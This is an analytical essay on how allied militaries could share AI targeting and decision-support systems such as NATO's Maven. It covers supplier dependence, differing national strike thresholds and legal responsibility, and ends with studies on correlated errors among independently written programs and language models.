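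Accounts of the NATO Maven Smart System's present status differ. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) includes a SHAPE statement that dates "full technical operational capability" to 22 June 2026. NCIA confirmed by letter that the system met all of the command's requirements, and NATO's accreditation board separately approved it for the classified network. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* omits the word "technical". Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, mentions only "initial operating capability".

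SHAPE's wording is the best guide, since its command is the one using the system. "Technical" probably means that the software did what the command had ordered, not that every headquarters was using it. The same statement describes wider installation in subordinate headquarters as a further step.

By the end of November, all 32 member states and everyone in Allied Command Operations had access, according to Forces News. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the rollout, says in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the system has more than 10,000 users. That number does not show how many rely on it for real decisions. David told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, but that a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

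Claims about the benefits also need care. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, relaying a report in *The Times*, says NATO's system lets 20 operators do the work of about 2,000 specialists. The XVIII Airborne Corps reported the same numbers for its own targeting work, so they may well describe the American corps rather than anything NATO has measured.

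### Four uses in a coalition

*Coalition Operations*, by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn (CSET, September 2026), is the most direct study of what such software can do for allies. It examines four uses, with Maven as the main example.

With a common operating picture, the commander could open the entry for the netted vehicles on a shared map and see both national reports and the images they were based on, instead of receiving two conclusions in separate messages.

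A shared platform can also support targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user of the American version selects a target that the AI has detected, then compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A coalition staff also has to know which contingents may take part. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn found staffs keeping national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", which software could search far more quickly.

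The third use is foreign disclosure, in which officials decide what they may show an ally. Before an American officer passes on a report about the vehicles, someone has to check which details the receiving ally may see. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* quotes a NATO official who counts five domains of operations, three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations, each of which could have its own rule, before accounting for nationality. Software can apply the written guidance and propose a version to release.

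The fourth is translation. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, according to Probasco, Mayo and Kahn.

The researchers find advantages in all four uses and conclude that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Their figures on security accreditation fit that conclusion. Accreditation can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO's Maven received initial accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. Since the software was much the same kind, the institutions probably account for a good part of the difference. However, this is only one case, and the researchers also list technical obstacles, such as different cybersecurity standards.

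Their conclusion gives Lynch's argument some support, because he too considers governance more important than new capability. But it also makes his remedy look harder, because an ally that withholds an image out of distrust for a partner will still withhold it after everyone has adopted the same metadata.

NATO also has no mechanism to enforce AI standards, according to CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from around 2024, and its members differ in their ethical judgments and in how they assess threats. Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* suggests using procurement instead. NATO would mandate interoperability standards for all new intelligence and surveillance equipment by 2029, while allies kept ownership of their data. That could work for equipment, since a supplier that ignored the standard would lose sales, but it would do less to stop a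 government from buying compliant equipment and then limiting what it shares.

US and European policies may also be moving apart. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, argues that the United States increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, while European states care more about safe, transparent and accountable use. Conflicting standards could cause some of the incompatibility that Lynch wants standards to prevent. The German Marshall Fund (2026) warns that governments could split the transatlantic defence market if they wrote such standards into their rules.

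### Dependence on one American supplier

According to 24 Канал's account of the *Times* report, France and Germany were among the NATO members worried about relying too heavily on Palantir, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system. SHAPE's announcement in June did not name the company, but Palantir's British chief executive, Louis Mosley, said that in a war NATO would use Palantir to plan its operations and strike its targets.

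ECFR describes the best precedent for the French and German worry. When Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, Ukraine could not at first use them against targets in internationally recognised Russian territory. The missiles were European, but Washington had to approve such strikes because the software and data for planning them fell under American export rules. The United States also temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025, the month NATO bought Maven.

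These cases concern Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, and neither involved Maven. But they show that control over mission software can amount to control over a weapon. The supplier's government then gains a share of decision authority that no coalition order assigns to it.

NATO replies that it controls the system. David told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every revision and update. A Palantir employee added that NATO owns the software. If this is accurate, Palantir could not simply switch Maven off or read NATO's files. But controlling updates does not mean NATO can write them. If the company or the US government ended its support, NATO would keep a working system, but it might slowly become outdated, and someone else would have to fix its faults. Neither David nor the company addressed this possibility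 in the interviews.

CSET reports that allies also face political backlash at home over contracts with American technology companies, and that recent US government actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about how reliable such suppliers are. Several governments now want sovereign AI, meaning systems they can build and run without depending on another state. El Español's *Japón se suma a la carrera militar de EEUU por la IA* (2026) names Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain as seeking their own military platforms. The Netherlands is also among Maven's supporters, so a government may want to use the shared system now while keeping the option to leave it later.

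Sovereign platforms would reduce dependence but could bring back the mismatches. Four national systems need six two-way connections if each pair builds its own, and ten systems need 45. With a common interface, each country needs to build only one. Lynch's standards would therefore become more valuable if allies gave up on a single platform.

ECFR proposes a compromise in which every participating government could read the platform's source code, and an independent multinational body would certify and distribute it. The Linux operating system works in a similar way. If Washington refused, Europe, Canada and Ukraine would build their own system, which ECFR accepts would be expensive. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* instead proposes that NATO adopt a code of conduct for its dealings with AI companies, covering, among other things,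 an exclusive group of suppliers.

Allies that stay out also risk losing access to shared information. The United States and its four closest intelligence partners are building their own shared picture, Project Arcadia. iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia* relays a report that a New Zealand commander warned in April that his country would be shut out of the partners' information exchanges if it did not join. New Zealand joined a month later. Australia has been more cautious with Maven, which it runs disconnected from its defence networks and with the AI functions switched off.

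### A shared picture and separate decisions

Even if the allies overcome all of this and both staffs open the same map on the same platform, they could still receive competing recommendations about the netted vehicles if they use different AI models. NATO's Maven is a platform that, according to SHAPE, supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Sharing it would align the staffs' data but would not ensure that they use the same model.

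Even the same model may answer the same prompt differently. Eurasia Review cites a Thinking Machines Lab experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different completions. The differences came from how the computer grouped requests for processing, and they disappeared once the researchers changed the underlying calculations. Most of the 80 may have differed only in phrasing, and the test did not involve targeting. It still supports the article's proposal that allies replay identical missions on each other's computers, under both light and heavy load, and check that permission limits hold.

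National restrictions on data also carry over to the platform. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the AI work on NATO's Maven, told SIGNAL Media that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the metadata can keep it out of the targeting workflow. Previously, staff had to remember the restriction. The change is a clear improvement for the country that supplied the image and gives it a reason to share.

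The tag could also leave two staffs with different information when they believe they have the same. Suppose a commercial satellite image shows farmers loading the vehicles, but the tag lets only the intelligence staff see it, not the targeting staff. Ally A's system may then recommend a strike, just as it would if an agent had skipped the civil affairs report, because a rule meant to prevent misuse of the image has hidden evidence against attacking. NATO could avoid this by letting restricted images count against a strike but never in favour of one, though the country that owns the image would have to agree.

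Even if both staffs see everything and arrive at 0.90, Ally A strikes and Ally B holds fire because their thresholds differ. Lynch's proposal for agreed thresholds covers both marking maps and launching strikes. Allies can probably agree that 0.80 is enough to mark "probable launchers" on a map, since a wrong symbol is easy to correct. But to agree that 0.80 is enough to strike, Ally B would have to accept Ally A's view of how bad a wrong strike is, which is a question for Ally B's government and voters.

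## The case for keeping national thresholds and declaring them in advance

If Ally B's voters will not accept a lower threshold for strikes, the allies can still tell each other in advance how their thresholds differ. People who favour this approach do not see a national threshold as a defect, because Ally B's government answers to its own courts and parliament for what its forces do, and it may have sent those forces only because it could keep its own rules.

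Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* makes the argument using the example of four states that might patrol the same waters. The United States gives autonomous systems the most freedom to use force, while Japan works under postwar constitutional limits, India insists on a strict interpretation of human control, and Australia keeps its rules close to those of its American and British partners. A scheme that required Japan to relax its constitutional position would fail politically there, so the article treats the differences as fixed and proposes a scheme that accommodates them.

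Public opinion also differs between allies. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. He thought either country's government might object if an ally used such weapons on its territory. The survey suggests why a government might find it hard to adopt an ally's rules, although it is more than six years old and opposition to a type of weapon does not imply a particular threshold.

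### Kosovo, Afghanistan and the red card

Coalitions had to manage such differences long before they used AI. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, notes that coalitions range from loose groups of states to close-knit structures with a single chain of command. Even NATO, which is near the close-knit end, has let its members limit what the alliance attacks.

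When NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 over Kosovo, the North Atlantic Council approved the campaign in phases. National governments, above all those in Washington, London and Paris, also reviewed the more sensitive targets. France objected to several targets in Belgrade, including bridges. A review could take days, and an objection from a major ally could stop a strike for everyone. The United States could avoid this process for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, whose missions it planned under separate American orders. The French defence ministry complained after the war that Washington had run part of the campaign outside NATO's structure.

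In Afghanistan, governments relied more on national caveats that they set beforehand. Some contingents could not leave their assigned region without permission from home, and others could not take part in certain kinds of offensive operation. Germany kept most of its troops in the north, which was quieter for much of the war. Allies fighting in the south complained that they faced more danger. Canada lost more than 150 soldiers and Germany about 60, although Germany usually had the larger contingent. But without caveats, some governments would probably have sent fewer soldiers or none.

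A red card lets a coalition member withhold its forces from an individual strike that would break its law or policy. The member posts a representative to the headquarters that plans the strikes, and the representative decides whether to use the card. Another member can still carry out the strike with its own aircraft, so each country can follow its own rules without imposing them on the rest. Britain and Australia had red cards during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

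A red card's usefulness depends on the information its holder has. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside devastated the surrounding neighbourhood, and at least 70 civilians died. The Netherlands could have withheld its aircraft. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that the country had depended heavily on American intelligence. A declared threshold would have the same weakness, since a state can apply it only to the evidence it receives.

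### Less time for consent

Lin-Greenberg argued early on that AI would strain these arrangements. He described a US exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent another platform for a closer look, and AI then chose the best platform for an attack and passed the target data to a destroyer.

Suppose a similar network warns an alliance during a crisis that an enemy is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. The allies would have to agree on a response before the launchers scattered. A government deciding alone would face the same deadline but would not have to negotiate. The enemy's use of AI could shorten the deadline.

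Allies may also differ in how much they trust the warning. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of respondents in Turkey trusted AI, compared with 21% in Canada and 13% in Japan. One government might therefore want to act on a recommendation while another still wanted confirmation.

Carnegie Endowment (2017) made the stronger claim that allies want a say in how they fight a war together, and that this becomes impossible if machines do the fighting. That seems too strong, because governments can consent in advance, as they already do through rules of engagement. But they would lose the chance to reconsider when a case differs from what they expected. Lin-Greenberg thinks the obstacles can be overcome and points out that allies have coped with short decision times before. His argument is a forecast, and he does not measure how much AI shortens the time allies have to consult.

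### Oktenli's proposal

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, published a proposal for giving that consent in advance in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026). He asks whose threshold governs when two allies operate the same autonomous kill chain under different rules, and who is accountable when they disagree. He recommends four steps:

- Each state declares its threshold in machine-readable form before a shared system enters service.
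- The shared system applies the most restrictive declared threshold by default.
- The system logs which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
- The allies rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

Oktenli uses "threshold" to mean the conditions under which a state permits a lethal action, including whether a person has to approve it. A minimum confidence score could be one of these conditions. He is writing about systems that act faster than a person can review, but the same steps could apply to a decision-support system, which could, for example, warn the commander that a recommended strike would break one ally's rules.

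Oktenli argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI require systems to be lawful, accountable, governable and traceable, but they do not settle which of two national thresholds prevails. Its plan for autonomous systems refers back to the same principles and to international law. Oktenli does not think the coalition commander solves the problem either, because a faster kill chain is meant to avoid waiting for the commander.

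In Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (2026), Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command says that members' differing rules on letting autonomous sensors fire weapons remain a hurdle. He also says that NATO wants sensors along its eastern border to trigger weapons across national boundaries. A sensor in Latvia might then trigger a gun in Lithuania, under whichever country's rules the network applied.

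The danger is less immediate than it may seem, because the officials quoted by Știrile ProTV expect people to keep choosing what the drones strike. Oktenli himself says the problem is not yet a crisis.

Software can already express rules of the kind he wants. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a format for giving AI agents machine-readable rules, with a sample card for an assistant that coordinates a coalition's drones. The card forbids autonomous strikes, sends every target designation to a person, enforces checks for friendly forces and keeps a tamper-proof log of overrides. The example shows that the format can hold such rules, but not that allies would interpret them in the same way. An approved area is easy to write as coordinates, but "imminent attack" is much harder to specify, and two allies could declare the same words and mean different things by them.

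### Three allies on one network

Oktenli illustrates the problem with three allies. One requires a person to authorise each engagement. Another permits autonomous engagement inside an approved area. The third treats the same action as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation. He argues that these rules conflict on a shared network, and that the allies may learn only afterwards which one the system followed.

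Three situations show what his default would do. For simplicity, each ally in them has only the one rule, and Ally Z's rule covers only an enemy who is attacking.

| Situation | Ally X | Ally Y | Ally Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks troops inside the area | Ask an officer | Engage | Engage |
| A drone attacks troops outside the area | Ask an officer | No rule applies | Engage |
| Enemy launchers are parked inside the area | Ask an officer | Engage | No rule applies |

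When the drone attacks inside the area, Ally X's rule is clearly the most restrictive, so the system refers the decision to an officer. In the other two situations, the answer depends on whether having no rule counts as a refusal.

*Towards a Formal Model of Privacy-Sensitive Dynamic Coalitions* (2012) describes a standard method programmers use to combine several rules on who may read or change a file. Each rule returns "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". Under a setting called "deny overrides", a single "deny" overrides any number of permits, which is close to Oktenli's default. But "not applicable" does not count as a "deny", so if the allies adopted this method, Ally X's rule would decide all three situations, and an officer could approve an attack on the parked launchers even though Ally Z had never consented.

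The allies could instead treat silence as refusal. The system would then fire only at an attacker, only inside the area and only after an officer had agreed. No ally's own rule requires all three conditions, so the shared system would be stricter than any ally's rule. The phrase "most restrictive" obscures this choice because it suggests that thresholds lie on a single scale, as the confidence thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 do. Actual rules can differ over place, target, weapon and who must approve.

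Geopolitical Monitor's scheme tries to put national thresholds on one scale. Each state publishes a profile that divides its rules into tiers, such as defensive interception only, engagement under human supervision, and engagement that the system initiates. Software matches equivalent tiers and finds the most conservative one that every member can endorse. If a tier has no equivalent in a partner's rules, the coalition may not use it. The software repeats the calculation whenever a member joins or leaves, a state amends its profile, or the mission changes. This would keep the result up to date, but people would still have to judge beforehand whether two countries' tiers mean the same thing.

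### Current German and American policy

Oktenli contrasts Germany with the United States to show that allied policies diverge. For Germany, he cites the 2021 coalition agreement, which he says rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and seeks an international ban on them. The government that made the agreement collapsed in November 2024, and a new one took office in May 2025 under a different agreement. A coalition agreement is also a political promise, not a law. The parties in the new government rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control in their 2018 coalition agreement, so the position may well have survived. But the 2021 text cannot establish what rules a German unit would follow in 2026.

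His account of American policy matches the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from that review, including human-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Geopolitical Monitor says the United States permits autonomous weapons for defined defensive uses, but the directive is broader, since officials can also approve other uses through the review process.

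The American rules may be changing, though. The Pentagon has apparently still not issued the update that the White House ordered. NDTV quotes the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a December memo set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If the United States had declared its threshold in the spring, it might have had to revise the declaration by the end of the year.

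Even the two older policies do not necessarily conflict. For example, a missile battery might fire automatically at incoming rockets while an operator watches and can stop it. The battery does not operate entirely without human control, so it could satisfy the German text as Oktenli describes it, and it could also allow appropriate human judgment. Oktenli has shown that the two governments use different language, but he has not identified an engagement that one permits and the other forbids. The relevant differences are more likely to be in rules of engagement, which states usually keep secret. This is a good reason to ask allies to declare them to one another.

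States would have to word their declarations carefully. According to Just Security, there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". NATO's research organisation published a report on "meaningful human control" in January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*), but Oktenli says that the United States rejects the phrase. Declarations would be easier to compare if they listed who approves what, and when, instead of relying on either term.

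### One ally's refusal and the others' freedom to act

Applying the most restrictive rule gives every member more power than a red card does. If Ally X refuses a strike, the shared system holds fire for Allies Y and Z too. Suppose ten allies would each permit 95% of proposed strikes. If they all object to the same 5%, the coalition can carry out 95%. If their objections are independent, it can carry out only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The true figure would probably lie between the two, because allied laws overlap considerably.

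A coalition could keep the red card's narrower effect by removing the objecting ally's weapons and data from a strike and letting the others continue. This works if the others have enough sensors and weapons of their own, but less well if the system is jointly owned or Ally X owns the only radar that can detect the target.

An article in Geopolitical Monitor proposes that the number of governments that must consent to a strike should depend on the type of strike. Each government would hold its own cryptographic keys, and the system would act only after enough governments had signed. One signature could be enough to intercept an incoming threat. An attack could require a majority if the members had vetted that type of target beforehand, and might require every member if they had not. For a patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, the article suggests that two of the four could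 approve an attack on a vetted type of target.

Japan and India might then find that the other two had approved a strike they would have refused. The article's answer is that all four had accepted that type of target beforehand and that no strike could exceed the strictest member's limit. This resembles the Council's approval of phases of the Kosovo air campaign, except that governments could still object to individual targets in Kosovo, such as a particular bridge.

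The exception for incoming threats is necessary because waiting can get people killed. A drone 2 kilometres away that flies at 40 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds. If eight such drones approach Ally Z's troops together and Ally X's officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only two shots before the drones hit. Four officers working in parallel could approve all eight. Without those officers, Ally X's caution would endanger Ally Z's soldiers. NATO's rules of engagement do not limit self-defence, and a shared default would have to respect that.

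But allies also disagree about what counts as defence. Shooting down a drone diving at a convoy is an easy case. Destroying a parked launcher because it may fire in ten minutes is harder to classify, and an ally that wanted to avoid the majority requirement would have a reason to call it interception. The estimate that the launcher is about to fire may itself come from an AI system.

Broken communications cause a similar problem. Under the Geopolitical Monitor scheme, the coalition's authority shrinks when it cannot reach a member, and reconnecting does not restore that authority without fresh authorisation. This prevents the software from operating on assumed consent, but it also gives the enemy a reason to jam the links before moving launchers. Units could continue under their standing authority, so the allies would need to agree before the mission what that authority covers.

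Declaring the rules carries a risk too. In an earlier article for Global Security Review, Oktenli warned that visibly different national rules give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates", yet he also proposed publishing each ally's profile. Allies could reduce the risk by sharing the profiles only among themselves. An enemy could still learn something by provoking different units and watching which ones respond, but that would be harder than reading a public document.

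The same article recommends a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it. That would help Ally X if it saw Ally Z's system attacking farm trucks. However, the allies would have to decide who may use the procedure. If every member could halt every system at any time, they would have created another veto. Exercises could give officers a contact that two members would treat differently and measure how long the officers take to resolve the disagreement. Gent told Defense News that one of NATO's recent trials on the eastern flank concentrated on connectivity. The units need connectivity, but testing it does not show whether they can agree.

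### Passing a strike to a more permissive ally

If Ally X's rules forbid a strike, the coalition can give the task to Ally Z. Commanders have long worked around national caveats this way, and it is legitimate when Ally Z makes its own lawful decision. AI could make the practice faster and harder to notice. Software that pairs targets with available weapons might search for a platform without restrictions and pass the task to Ally Z within seconds. If it did this routinely, Ally X's restrictions would have little effect on what the coalition destroyed.

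One ally can be deeply involved in a strike that another carries out. Germany had a reputation for strict caveats, but in September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike by American aircraft on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd around the tankers as a warning, but the colonel wanted the strike. Their bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation of the colonel in 2010 after concluding that he had believed only insurgents were there.

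A log of the rule applied, as Oktenli proposes, would show that the system used Ally Z's threshold. It would be more useful if it also showed that the system first considered Ally X's platform and why it switched. Ally X could then see whether its partners were using its sensors to find targets that its own forces could not attack. Ally X could also attach a restriction to its data, like the "not for targeting" tag in NATO's Maven, so that its limits still applied when an image reached an ally's network.

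### When a supplier of data shares responsibility

Oktenli names three candidates for command responsibility, but says nobody designates one in advance: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors and data cued it, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. The law does at least make a state responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces, so if Ally Z's battery carries out an unlawful strike, Ally Z is responsible. It is harder to determine whether Ally X, which supplied the image or the recommendation, is also responsible.

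The International Law Commission, a UN body that helps codify international law, set out the main rule on assisting another state's unlawful act in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The assisting state is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful for it to commit. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as part of customary law in 2007. According to the commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to help the unlawful act and actually contribute to it. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply the intent requirement.

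Suppose Ally X sends a drone image of vehicles under netting, and Ally Z attacks what turn out to be farm trucks. If Ally X believed the vehicles were launchers and had no warning that they might not be, it lacked the knowledge that Article 16 requires. Its position would be much worse if its analysts had seen farmers loading the trucks, Ally Z had announced that it would attack them anyway, and Ally X had kept sending live coordinates.

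In an intermediate case, Ally X might know that three earlier strikes based on its data had hit civilians, but know nothing specific about these trucks. Some lawyers would say that awareness of a general risk does not count as knowledge of the circumstances. Others would hold Ally X responsible if it had deliberately avoided finding out. The case against it would become stronger with each further strike that hit civilians.

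A difference in thresholds does not by itself make an ally legally responsible for assisting an unlawful act. If Ally X would strike only at 0.95 and Ally Z strikes lawfully at 0.80, the strike breaks Ally X's policy but no rule of international law. Ally X's government might still face anger at home for taking part. Oktenli's concern that cautious allies could become party to strikes their own rules forbid covers both unlawful strikes and lawful strikes that break only an ally's policy, but the two call for different remedies.

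Ally X can also be responsible for its own conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If Ally X's officers helped plan the strike and ignored evidence about the farmers, they may have failed in that duty. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect the law of war and to "ensure respect" for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as requiring states to use their influence on partners, while the United States does not accept that it creates such a duty towards other states' forces.

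When allies share machines, it is less obvious whose forces have acted. Oktenli reports that the Australian, British and American navies have shown in exercises that they can control one another's autonomous systems. If an Australian crew steers an American drone boat, one state owns the boat and another directs it. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists what legally defines an autonomous system's nationality among the topics the US Air Force wants researched. Existing law may help, because it can attribute the conduct of one state's forces to another state that has taken full control of them. Allies could avoid some disputes by agreeing before a mission who answers for each system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this, a registry that ties every AI system to at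 least one identified legal person and checks the system's authority when it acts.

Declarations and logs would also make it harder for an ally to claim ignorance. If Ally Z has declared that it attacks without human approval, and the log shows that Ally X's images led to several strikes on civilians, Ally X can hardly say it was unaware of the danger. Its lawyers might therefore advise against receiving the log, although investigators could treat that as deliberate avoidance. An ally that did read the log could attach conditions to its data or stop sending it before the next strike.

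## The case for treating disagreement between systems as a safeguard

Common standards and declared thresholds are meant to make allied systems conflict less often, or at least more predictably, but there is a case for preserving some of the conflict. Suppose Ally A's system identifies the vehicles under netting as missile launchers and Ally B's identifies them as farm trucks. If the allies mean the same thing by "launcher", one system is wrong, and the commander learns this before anyone fires. If both allies used Ally A's system, both would report launchers, and the commander would have no warning that the vehicles might be farm trucks.

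In *The Triage Trap*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Talbert (2026) worries about alternatives that the commander never sees. He describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows a single building highlighted by an AI system. He calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander can see the other targets. He wants military doctrine to state when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. For the netted vehicles, the screen might show "launchers, 0.69; farm trucks, 0.31" with the evidence for each.

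Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise in which he helped play the enemy. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. It then ranked that camera below others with higher-confidence matches. Another sensor later suggested that the man had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The team found the error because a second source contradicted the first. Talbert offers this as an illustration and does not claim it proves his case.

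A single system could meet Talbert's requirement by listing its second-best guess. That would keep farm trucks on the screen as a possibility, but both guesses would come from the same model and the same image. A second system can add much more if it makes different mistakes.

### Requiring both systems or accepting either

Suppose a valley contains 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. A system detects 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. It flags 45 real targets and 95 other objects, so only 32% of the objects it flags are real targets. This share is low despite the system's fairly low error rates because the valley has 19 harmless objects for every target.

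A second system with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first's, would have a 10% chance of flagging a given truck and a 10% chance of missing a given launcher, whether or not the first system made the same error.

If the force requires both systems to flag an object, it detects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real targets and wrongly nominates 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of other objects. If it accepts a flag from either system, it detects 99% of real targets, because it misses only the 1% that both systems miss. But it also wrongly nominates 19% of other objects, because both systems leave only 81% of them unflagged.

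| Rule | Real targets nominated | Other objects nominated | Share of nominations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both systems | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Either system | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

Compared with using one system, requiring both to agree avoids 85.5 false nominations but misses 4.5 more real targets. Requiring agreement is therefore better unless missing a target is more than 19 times as bad as a false nomination. Accepting a nomination from either system makes sense only above that ratio, for example when a nomination only sends a drone to take another look. A force could therefore take another look when either system nominates a target, but propose a strike only when both do.

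The two systems disagree about 180 objects, of which 9 are real targets. That is 5%, the same as the share of targets in the whole valley, because one flag and one rejection cancel out when the systems have equal error rates. An officer who sees only the first system's flag should think the object has a 32% chance of being a target. If the second system agrees, the chance rises to 81%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 5%, but an officer who never sees the disagreement will still think it is 32%.

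Merging two systems' scores into one can hide their disagreement. Scores of 0.95 and 0.15 average 0.55, and so do scores of 0.56 and 0.54. In the first case, the staff should find out what one system detected and the other did not. In the second, both systems are uncertain, and the staff probably needs a better image.

These gains disappear if both systems err on the same objects. They then flag the same 45 targets and the same 95 harmless objects, so either rule gives the same result as a single system. The systems never disagree, and an officer who takes their agreement as confirmation will believe that a nomination is 81% likely to be correct when the true figure is still 32%.

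### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Computer scientists have tested the assumption of independence in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the majority answer counts. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the method on a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming threat.

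Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

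The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis all involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. Knight and Leveson studied a single problem with fairly short programs, and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than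 theory predicts. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Their 69 attempts used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Agents from different companies made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

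Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took a majority vote. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. About a third of the possible groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged about 416 failures, so voting seems to have done little about the mistakes that many programs shared.

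Some engineers treat disagreement between programs as an alarm instead of settling it by vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Around Gothenburg in Sweden, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These designs work because the crew can land without the system and the trains can wait. Holding fire on the netted vehicles could serve the same purpose, but if they are launchers about to fire on a city, waiting is not safe either.

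### Correlated errors in language models and image software

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, and when both were more accurate. Two allies who each buy the best model available may therefore get systems whose errors are less independent than they expect.

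Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of votes:

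effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. Nine models provide about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

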